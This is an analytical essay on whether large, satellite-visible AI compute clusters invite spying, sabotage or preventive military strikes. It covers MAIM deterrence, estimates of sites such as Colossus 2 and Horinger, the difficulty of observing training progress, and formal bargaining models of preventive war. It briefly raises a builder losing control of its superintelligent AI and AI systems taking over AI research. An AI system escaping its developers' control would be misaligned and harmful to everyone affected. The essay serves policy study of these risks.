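# Whether a large, openly visible compute cluster provokes espionage, cyberattack or pre-emptive strikes

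## The argument that a visible cluster invites attack

Companies train the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres so large that anyone with satellite images can find them. Since 2024, several writers on strategy have argued that such a site would endanger its owner, especially if a government built it as a national project to win a lasting lead over other powers. They expect that rival states would spy on, sabotage or bomb the site rather than let its owner complete the work.

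The best-known version comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a national project to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) in a compound in the American desert, and argues that the compound would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Rivals would fear that the builder might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control, which would threaten the survival of every other state. The paper then proposes a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage keeps any state from making the attempt.

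They were answering a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. AGI usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but the Commission used the term for systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

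The Commission's proposal is more modest than its name suggests. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating from the defense secretary, which moves a project's orders to the front of suppliers' queues. Its recommendation doesn't mention a site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang added the desert compound, presumably with Los Alamos in mind, and their objection applies most strongly to a project built that way. Contracts spread across many companies' existing sites would offer a rival no single obvious target.

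Three months earlier, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion through a stricter argument, based on the assumptions behind the case for racing. Anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence must believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They must also believe that states are rational and well enough informed to know this, since otherwise there would be nobody to race against. But leaders in Beijing and Moscow can reason the same way. If they do, they will see an American project as a threat to their countries' survival, and it becomes reasonable for them to steal its results or risk a limited war to stop it.

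Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the builder might avoid attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no reason to race. The builder might try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work because power use, supply chains, construction and researchers' activity would give it away. Rivals might also hold back because they expect to win, but only while the race is very close, which would leave no time to spare for safety. Tight security does not help much either. It can stop a rival from copying the work and shrinking the lead, but it leaves force as the rival's remaining option, and gathering the project in one guarded place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

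As they acknowledge, this is an internal critique, which assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and does not try to show it. A reader who doubts that assumption can reject their conclusion, but also loses the main reason to race. Whether any government actually believes superintelligence would be decisive is a factual question that the argument cannot settle.

### The target

A compute cluster is a large number of AI chips linked to work as one machine, in one data centre or a few close together. Its most important use is the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model. The finished model is a file of numbers, called the model weights, so anyone who copies that file has the model.

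Bombing a cluster can end a training run and prevent the next one, but it does not destroy weights that someone has already copied to another site. An attacker who wants to keep a model from existing therefore has to act before the run is over. A thief does best to wait until there are weights worth stealing.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and other evidence, and ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest. Its owner, SpaceXAI, has 1,246 megawatts there for computing hardware alone, and the chips match about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for computing capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, is second in power at 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts San Diego's average draw at about 800 megawatts. It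 lists Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as the largest site under construction, expected to reach 2,263 megawatts by 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The trend is clear despite this uncertainty, as Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

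Epoch AI has found no site in China comparable to Colossus 2. Its *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Most of this literature therefore casts the United States as the builder and China as the state that must decide how to respond.

Companies own the largest clusters, though, and none of these is a desert compound. A single site may run many jobs at once for several customers. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic. An observer who measures a site's power supply learns how large a training run it could hold, but very little about whether one is under way.

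### Prevention, pre-emption and the milder responses

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the word "preemptive", as do Katzke and Futerman, who explain that they mean an attack before superintelligence exists. Scholars of war use the word more narrowly, for an attack on a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. They call an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. Bombing a half-built cluster for fear of the balance of power in three years' time would be preventive, and so would nearly all the attacks described as pre-emptive in this debate. Burdette and Demelash use the accurate term in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They add that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself as well as to deny them to others, a possibility that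 the desert-compound picture leaves out.

Pre-emption in the strict sense matters less to this argument. It could arise if a state believed that its rival had a system able to track its missile submarines and was days away from using it, or if the two were already in a crisis over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack at such a moment.

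Pre-emptive and preventive attacks differ most in how much time the attacker has. A government that expects missiles tomorrow gains nothing by waiting, but one that fears a training run due to finish next year can wait to see whether the project stalls and try something less drastic first. Its forecast may also be wrong, and its generals and allies will say so. Preventive strikes are therefore harder to decide on, which is a reason for some doubt when a writer concludes that a rival would strike because it would be frightened.

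A rival has many options short of war. The mildest is to watch the cluster, using satellites, intercepted messages or insiders. The next is to steal the model weights or the research behind them, which leaves the cluster running and gives the thief a share of the gain. In covert sabotage, hackers or insiders secretly damage the cluster, and the saboteur hopes that the damage will pass for a fault, or at least that attribution (establishing who did it) will fail. An open cyberattack gives up that secrecy to do more harm or to do it faster. A physical strike uses missiles, drones, aircraft or explosives. The most extreme outcome is a wider war, which hardly anyone would choose as a way to close a data centre, but which a strike could easily start.

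The argument is much stronger for espionage than for military strikes. A giant cluster will almost certainly attract spies, since states spy on ordinary companies too. The claim that a state would bomb one on the soil of a nuclear-armed power is a large one and needs its own evidence. The literature does not always separate the two. The "limited preemptive attack" that Katzke and Futerman describe could consist of cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones, and a government would weigh those options very differently.

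### Five premises

For a visible cluster to bring on an attack, five things have to be true of some rival state.

1. It sees the cluster.
2. It reads the cluster as a bid for decisive advantage, a lead so great that rivals, nuclear-armed ones included, could no longer resist its holder.
3. It believes that the advantage would be real, lasting and dangerous to it.
4. It can stop or delay the project at a cost it can bear.
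5. It prefers doing so to racing, copying or bargaining.

All five premises must hold at once. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. At 60% each, it is about one in thirteen. These figures are made up, but they show that premises can each seem likely and still be unlikely to all hold. Milder responses require fewer premises. Watching the cluster requires only the first, and a thief must think the model valuable but needs no view about domination.

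The first premise looks the most likely to be true, at least for the buildings. But it matters more whether a rival would notice progress inside them in time to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), holds that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI moved from human level to far beyond it over months or years. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough might surprise China, though the fairly steady progress so far makes that less likely.

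A cluster's purpose is harder to judge than its size, and the American government has lately made it harder. The Manhattan Project comparison has spread well beyond the Commission. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. A Chinese analyst could take that as a declaration of the second premise. But an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 replaced the official term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains, so the term now also covers school courses and chip exports. The flagship programme among these initiatives, the Genesis Mission, is a science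 programme. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it, for 278 research projects that use AI. A rival therefore has to decide whether to believe the government's language, which suggests a bid for dominance, or its budget, which so far suggests faster laboratory work.

The third premise depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war. Even leaders who take it seriously may doubt that it could neutralize their nuclear weapons. IAPS lists this as one reason not to expect a decisive advantage, noting that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. The other fear that Hendrycks, Schmidt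 and Wang described does not depend on this premise or the second. A government that expects the Americans to lose control of their own system has a motive to stop them even if it is sure they seek no advantage.

Katzke and Futerman's case seems weakest at its fourth premise. They write that an adversary might judge that it could keep a limited attack limited, which is possible. Their evidence of how states would behave is a war game about an AI race, in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players presumably accept from the start that the technology is as powerful as the designers say, while real cabinets have to be persuaded. Rendall and colleagues are more hesitant. They write that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity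 that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again, especially if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

A rival also has alternatives to attacking. It has less reason to attack if it thinks it can catch up, and even less if it can steal the weights. It can bargain too. In Katzke and Futerman's own model, both powers would rather hold back together than race, provided each trusts the other to do the same. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang against their critics, starts from the premise that states have a strong incentive to *threaten* sabotage. Such a threat is already a form of bargaining, and if it works, the cluster is left intact.

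### What "provokes" means

The claim that a cluster provokes an attack implies that the same cluster would not have drawn the same response if it had been hidden or built for another declared purpose.

If the same chips and project were hidden underground, and a rival learned of them from an agent and attacked anyway, then the visibility of an open site would contribute little beyond its coordinates. If the halls instead stayed in plain view but the owner rented out computing power to banks and film studios, and the rival left them alone, then the provocation would be the original project's purpose. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are already fairly close to this second case, as commercial sites that anyone can look at.

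An existing war can also be enough reason to attack a data centre. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as part of its conflict with the United States. Countries at war attack their enemies' property, so these strikes can be explained without a theory of superintelligence.

Hiding a cluster may not be safer than building it openly. Katzke and Futerman point out that the same signs that make a project hard to keep secret would let states verify an agreement not to build superintelligence. A rival that can see a site can also check, to some extent, that nothing alarming is happening there. A rival that discovers a hidden site late lacks that reassurance and has to ask why the builder hid it.

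## What rivals can and cannot see

A foreign government does not need spies to find a large compute cluster, because Epoch AI finds them without any special access. An intelligence service also has better cameras, intercepted messages and perhaps informants, so what Epoch AI can establish is roughly the least that the US and Chinese governments know about each other's sites. It is harder to establish the other part of the first premise, that a rival can see the work inside those sites.

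### The outward signs

Construction gives a rival the longest warning of new capacity. At Huawei's Horinger site, builders began clearing land on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. Anyone who photographs the site every few months can therefore roughly estimate next year's capacity as well as this year's.

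Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of what a building contains. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can see it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, note that modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have very few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of their count.

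Analysts also look for electrical equipment. Epoch AI marks substations, on-site power plants and backup generators in its satellite images. These set a rough upper limit on how much power a site can draw, though the owner may draw much less. To tell whether a finished building is running, analysts look for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and spinning fans. The fans leave coloured ghost images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment.

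Documents supply some of the missing information. A local government announced that one Horinger building had completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers and estimated that the building would open in December. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Claims about the future deserve more caution, since companies and local officials like to announce big plans. Epoch AI mentions a report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but treats that second phase as unconfirmed.

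Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a finished building, so analysts track them through sales and shipments. This is easier because few companies can make advanced chips. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a supply chain that runs through Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. He expects tracking to become more complicated as China makes more of its own chips, but to remain feasible because a leading-edge chip factory is too expensive to go unnoticed.

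### From cooling towers to chips

Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units at Horinger to estimate that four densely cooled buildings there could support 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Server halls are seldom full, so Epoch AI multiplies that figure by the district's reported occupancy rate, about 76%, which gives roughly 217 megawatts. One of the four buildings had not yet started up, so about 170 megawatts were in use.

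Estimating the number of chips from the site's power requires a guess about which chips Huawei installed. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips go into service four months after their sale, and matched Huawei's sales over time to each building's opening date. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each chip would then use about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the whole site would match about 81,000 H100s.

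The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye checked the estimate against total production. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have needed about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the country's largest sites.

On these figures Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or nearer 5% using the 1.5 million H100s in Epoch AI's ranking. The uncertainty is large, but even at the top of the confidence interval Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the American site would still be far ahead.

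Horinger uses about 14% as much power for computing as Colossus 2 but has only about 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. An observer who counted megawatts and assumed Nvidia chips would have overestimated the Chinese site's computing capacity by a factor of two or more.

### What the estimate leaves out

Brundage argues that even perfect knowledge of where the computing hardware is would not be enough for stability between states, because a rival could still be unsure who controls the hardware, what they use it for and how good their algorithms are.

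Who owns a data centre is a poor guide to who controls the computing power inside it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, because several developers mostly rent. Anthropic, for instance, rents some of its capacity from Google, so a Chinese analyst looking at the roof of a Google data centre could not tell whose model was running inside. A company can also run its work in a data centre in another country.

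How a site is used is even harder to see. The same chips can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A large AI site may not even be working for a leading laboratory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimated in May 2026 that the companies building the most advanced models accounted for less than half of the world's AI computing power, but said the share of Anthropic and OpenAI might grow quickly. Brundage thinks external signs alone are unlikely to show whether a site's purpose is civilian or military, or whether its use is authorized. He is more hopeful about combining software inspection with special hardware that could verify certain facts about a model without revealing the rest. Unlike satellite observation, that would require the builder's cooperation.

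The same problem applies to whole countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a national total and argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information. It favours requiring sellers to establish who is buying, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Even an accurate national total would not show how much computing power goes to secret weapons projects and how much to consumer products such as shopping assistants.

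Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Brundage, contrasts AI with nuclear arms. Governments could count missiles, whereas progress in AI comes largely from data, private code and what happens inside company clusters. She thinks tracking computing power and energy use can help states signal what they are doing, but she worries about the long period in which they can see that something important is under way and cannot tell how far it has gone.

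### Capacity and achievement

The amount of computation behind a model is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Rivals can roughly estimate the number of chips and their speed from satellite images and sales records. Only the owner knows how efficiently the chips worked together and how long the training run lasted, so rivals cannot calculate the total computation precisely. Even the exact total would not reveal the owner's algorithms, which determine how capable a model a given amount of computation produces.

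Outsiders rarely get to check their estimates of training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

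In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) responded to the disclosure by worrying that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters might no longer work. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 operations. The word "most" therefore calls for some caution.

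Still, the figure suggests that a site like Horinger, with 7% of the largest cluster's capacity, is big enough to train a model near the frontier, provided its owner has algorithms as good as Anthropic's. Satellite images can't show whether Huawei or its customers have such algorithms. Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, at about half that speed. If the chips achieved a third of their 16-bit peak, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks, and Colossus 2 in about three days. Horinger's first building, with an estimated 42 megawatts, would need about six months. This rough calculation covers only a successful run. Failed attempts, experiments and serving the finished model to users all add a great deal of computation.

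A cluster's visible capacity is evidence of what its owner could attempt, but fairly weak evidence of what the owner has achieved. A rival that judges by size may overrate a huge site whose owner splits it among several customers, or underrate a modest one that runs excellent algorithms.

Capabilities can also rise sharply with little outward change. Laboratories first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. According to Kaplan's data in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

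Kaplan's charts also included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, pointed out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Foreign intelligence services may have already known about these models. If so, they learned about them from people or networks, because a new model does not change how a data center looks.

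### Could a builder hide a cluster?

Whether a cluster can be hidden depends mostly on its size, and clusters of the size that dominates this debate look almost impossible to hide. Utility and grid planners have to know about a gigawatt site, and so do thousands of construction workers. Building it underground would hide the halls, but the heat would still have to leave as warm air, warm water or vapour, which infrared cameras can detect. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja also argue in AI Frontiers that leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily.

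Smaller sites are easier to hide. The supply of chips limits what a state could hide, but only loosely in China's case. If Horinger took 11% of Huawei's 910C chips, another site of the same size would not stand out in the sales total. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search is decent evidence against a very large hidden site in those hubs, but weaker evidence against a military site elsewhere or a cluster that a Chinese company rents abroad.

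A builder might also leave the site in plain view and hide its purpose. A 42-megawatt building among other data centres would attract little attention, and on the rough figures above it could train a model using 10^26 operations in half a year. Observers might infer from its cooling towers that it held AI chips, but they could not tell from the towers whether the chips served a secret project or a cloud service. The owner could also run a real cloud service in the same building as cover. Rivals would be more likely to learn of such a project from an engineer who talked or an intercepted message than from a photograph.

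Training could also be spread over many sites. When thousands of chips train one model, each group works on its own portion of the data, and the groups must regularly combine their updates to the model. The links that carry these updates are very fast inside one hall but slower between cities, so the chips may sit idle unless engineers find ways to exchange updates less often. Companies can already train across sites at some scale. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models described training across more than one data centre.

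China has built a network that might serve this purpose. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on a data centre company's blog, describes a facility that began operating on 3 December 2025, connects 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. A frontier model trained over the network would be much stronger evidence that it works than an efficiency claim, so the 98% is best taken as a sign of what China is aiming for.

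If distributed training works well, the size of the largest visible site becomes a poor measure of threat. A rival would have to work out which of many ordinary-looking sites belonged to the same project and add them up, and it would have no single building to target. The total number of chips would stay the same, however, so estimates based on chip production would lose less accuracy than those based on satellite images. Spreading a project out also requires more staff, permits and fibre-optic lines, any of which could reveal it.

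### Would a rival know when to act?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold uses these difficulties to argue against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires each side to follow the other's progress closely enough to know when to intervene. He expects both the United States and China to fail at this.

His main complaint is that the theory relies too heavily on data centres, chips and computing power, when new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. He points to the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies were using. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Kaplan's disclosure, sixteen months after Arnold wrote,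 strengthens the point. Outsiders had misjudged a San Francisco company that publishes a good deal about its work, so they could easily misjudge a secretive one.

Arnold describes two errors American officials might make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and order unnecessary sabotage. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late. He thinks governments would fear the second error more, because they would expect a rival's dominance to last, and that this fear could lead them to attack on weak evidence.

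Speed makes both errors more likely, since a breakthrough might come and go before analysts agree on what they are seeing. Analysts also have many places to watch, as Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models. Watching a rival more closely for reassurance can itself raise tension, because a spy who measures its progress is hard to tell apart from one who steals its methods.

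Hendrycks and Khoja replied in AI Frontiers that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that their proposals would reduce them. For example, states could agree to inspections or to technical checks on chip locations. They also think rivals would have time to react. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely, and they say most projections put months to years between that point and superintelligence.

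This is a reasonable defence of their theory, since a critic ought to compare it with a race that has no such checks. But they largely agree with Arnold on whether a visible cluster invites attack. They write that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly drive states toward "early or miscalculated escalation". The threshold they propose is also among the hardest things to see from outside. From above, a hall where AI systems are designing their successors looks like one where they are answering customers, so a rival may not know when the months or years of warning have begun and could make little use of them.

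AI companies could make it easier to see what their clusters are used for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI does and how the company divides its computing power, and says the company plans to give outside evaluators deep access. A rival government would still have to decide whether to believe the numbers.

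A lab's data is hard to interpret even for people with access to it. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's models have been improving at text prediction four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured capabilities. Researchers disagree about why.

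If people working at the site cannot determine how fast the work is progressing, a foreign intelligence service with photographs and a few informants is unlikely to do better. A cautious government could respond by waiting and spying more, but a frightened one could judge the danger by the site's size, because that is all it can measure with any confidence.

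## Why a rival's growing power can lead to attack

A state that finds a rival's cluster and works out its purpose still needs a reason to attack it. Political scientists have a theory of preventive attack that covers armies, territory and oil as well as AI, and it is precise enough to use in calculations.

### Why states should be able to avoid war

War destroys lives and property, so the two sides together have less after it than before. Suppose two states both claim a province worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40, such as an even split. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a division always exists under broad conditions. He also found two reasons why even rational leaders sometimes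 fail to agree on one.

One explanation is private information. Leaders know more about their own strength and determination than their opponents do, and they have reasons to bluff or to hide their strength. In 1904 most European observers expected Russia to beat Japan, and Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Fearon points out that the Japanese had much better intelligence and a clearer idea of how well their own army could fight. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. Rendall and colleagues describe a modern equivalent, in which a state enters a confrontation unaware that hackers have already compromised its systems. The hackers' government could not reveal this advantage without risking its loss.

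The other explanation is the commitment problem, which matters more for a growing AI project. A rising state may sincerely offer a fair division today, but no court or police force can hold it to that division once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on that oil, though Iraq was never going to invade it. A Chinese government could similarly fear an American lead in AI, without expecting American troops, if it thought the lead would let Washington dictate terms on trade or Taiwan.

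This problem can arise in Fearon's model even though each side knows the other's motives perfectly and both would like to avoid the costs of war. He argues that before 1914 Russia could not credibly have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, because once it had grown stronger, it would have been drawn to pursue a more aggressive policy that Austria would have had to accept. He thinks German fear of Russia's growth contributed to the First World War mainly by making German leaders more willing to risk war in a crisis that had other causes. Fear of a rival's AI might similarly make leaders more reckless in a quarrel over something else.

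The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. But once it is weaker, giving in will usually hurt it less than fighting, so its threat to fight later is hard to believe.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to AI. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. Any penalty for breaking the promise, such as a damaged reputation or a large financial loss, might seem trivial compared with what the United States could gain. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change the people who hold it. A rival could therefore believe that an American president was sincere and still doubt that the promise would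 last.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues from Fearon's theory that war is a significant risk before any state reaches superintelligence. Whether that follows depends on how large a shift in power it would take to cause one.

### How large the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for wars of this kind. A simple version of it has a declining state and a rising state that divide a stake worth 1 every year, for ever. It uses five quantities:

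- p is the share of the stake that the declining state would win, on average, by fighting now.
- D is the drop in that share after the shift in power, so that fighting next year would win only p − D.
- c1 is the cost of war to the declining state, as a lasting loss each year.
- c2 is the same cost for the rising state.
- d is the discount factor, which is what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today.

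A benefit of 1 every year is worth 1 + d + d² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). If the declining state fights now, it can therefore expect

(p − c1) / (1 − d)

If it waits, the rising state can try to buy it off. This year the rising state can offer the entire stake, worth 1. It cannot credibly offer as much later, because from next year it could get 1 − p + D − c2 a year by fighting, and it would never accept less. That leaves at most p − D + c2 a year for the declining state. The best peace it can count on is worth

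1 + d(p − D + c2) / (1 − d)

Fighting now is better when the value of war exceeds the value of this peace. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d·D > (1 − d)(1 − p) + c1 + d·c2

The left side is the declining state's loss from the shift in power. The right side is the sum of what it could gain from peace. The term (1 − d)(1 − p) is the gain from receiving the whole stake for one year instead of a share p. The term c1 is the war costs the declining state avoids, and d·c2 is what the rising state saves by avoiding a later war and could hand over as a concession.

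Suppose d is 0.95, p is 0.5 and both costs are 0.1. The right side is then 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.095 = 0.22, and dividing by 0.95 gives a threshold of about 0.23. The declining state would attack if it expected its share to fall from 0.5 to below about 0.27 within a year. The rising state could promise the declining state more than that, but would have no reason to keep the promise.

Powell argues that shifts in power are dangerous when they are both large and rapid. A drop of 0.4 in one year is well over the threshold, but the same drop spread over twenty years is only 0.02 a year, and the rising state can offer enough each year to keep the peace. A sudden breakthrough in AI would therefore be more dangerous than steady progress towards the same lead.

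A rising state can also have a reason to limit its gains in power, since a smaller shift in the balance of power may save it from attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others gain some too, and sometimes did.

The threshold depends heavily on how the two states would bargain after the shift. The figure of 0.23 assumes that the declining state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Fearon instead assumes that the stronger state demands so much that its rival would only just rather concede than fight. With the same numbers, the threshold falls to about 0.03, because the declining state ends up no better off than if it had fought the later war. A real case would presumably lie between these two extremes. Powell measures losses from war differently, as the fraction of the stake that war permanently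 destroys. If war destroyed a fifth of it, and both states cared about the future almost as much as the present, his threshold would be 0.25.

An AI lead could both cause the shift in power and lower the threshold for attack. If the lead let the rising state win a later war without losses, c2 would be zero and the threshold would fall from 0.23 to 0.13.

Uncertainty about how much power will shift can make an attack less likely. The standard models assume that leaders know the size of the shift, but real leaders have to guess. *Peaceful Uncertainty* includes this uncertainty in its model and finds that commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. If Chinese leaders saw a 40% chance of losing their whole share of 0.5 to an American project, their expected loss would be 0.2, just under the threshold of 0.23. Patell and Guest similarly argue that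 a promise of restraint doesn't have to reassure rivals as much if they already doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one against them.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If keeping up with a rival costs a great deal every year, a state may prefer one expensive attempt to remove the threat. An AI race that required ever larger clusters could tempt a government to attack even if it was keeping up.

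### What nuclear retaliation changes

Now suppose the rising state has nuclear weapons and could use them in reply, so that c1 is 0.6. The right side becomes 0.025 + 0.6 + 0.095 = 0.72, and the threshold rises to about 0.76. The declining state has only a share of 0.5 to lose, so no shift is large enough to make it attack. A simpler way to see this is that fighting now would be worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 a year, so the declining state would do better to hand over the entire stake. This is also true under Fearon's harsher assumption about later bargaining.

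This is a strong reason to doubt that China or the United States would start a war over the other's cluster, but its strength depends on how likely nuclear retaliation is. The cost c1 is an average over everything that might follow an attack, including the chance that the other side never uses its nuclear weapons. Suppose leaders saw a 20% chance of nuclear retaliation costing 0.6, and otherwise expected a conventional war costing 0.1. The average cost would be 0.2 and the threshold about 0.34, so a large enough shift in power could again lead to war. But 0.6 is a low figure for a nuclear war. If nuclear retaliation would cost five times the stake, a chance of just over 5% would rule out an attack.

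The size of the stake also matters, because the model measures the damage from conflict relative to it. Leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake will risk more damage than leaders who fear losing an export market. Patell and Guest think an adversary could decide that the risk of nuclear war is worth accepting to escape a threat to its sovereignty. That judgement would depend mainly on what its leaders believed AI could do.

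### A strike that only buys time

In these models, a war settles the dispute permanently, but a missile strike on a data centre may miss, or may only delay the shift in power until the owner rebuilds.

With d at 0.95, delaying the shift by two years spares the attacker only about a tenth of the loss it would avoid by preventing the shift permanently. A five-year delay spares it less than a quarter. If the strike has an even chance of failing, both figures halve. The attacker could strike again each time the owner rebuilt, but every strike would carry a new risk of retaliation. An attack that only delays a project is therefore worth making only if the attacker loses little by it. Covert sabotage can meet that condition if nobody finds out who did it, but a government that sends missiles can't expect to stay anonymous.

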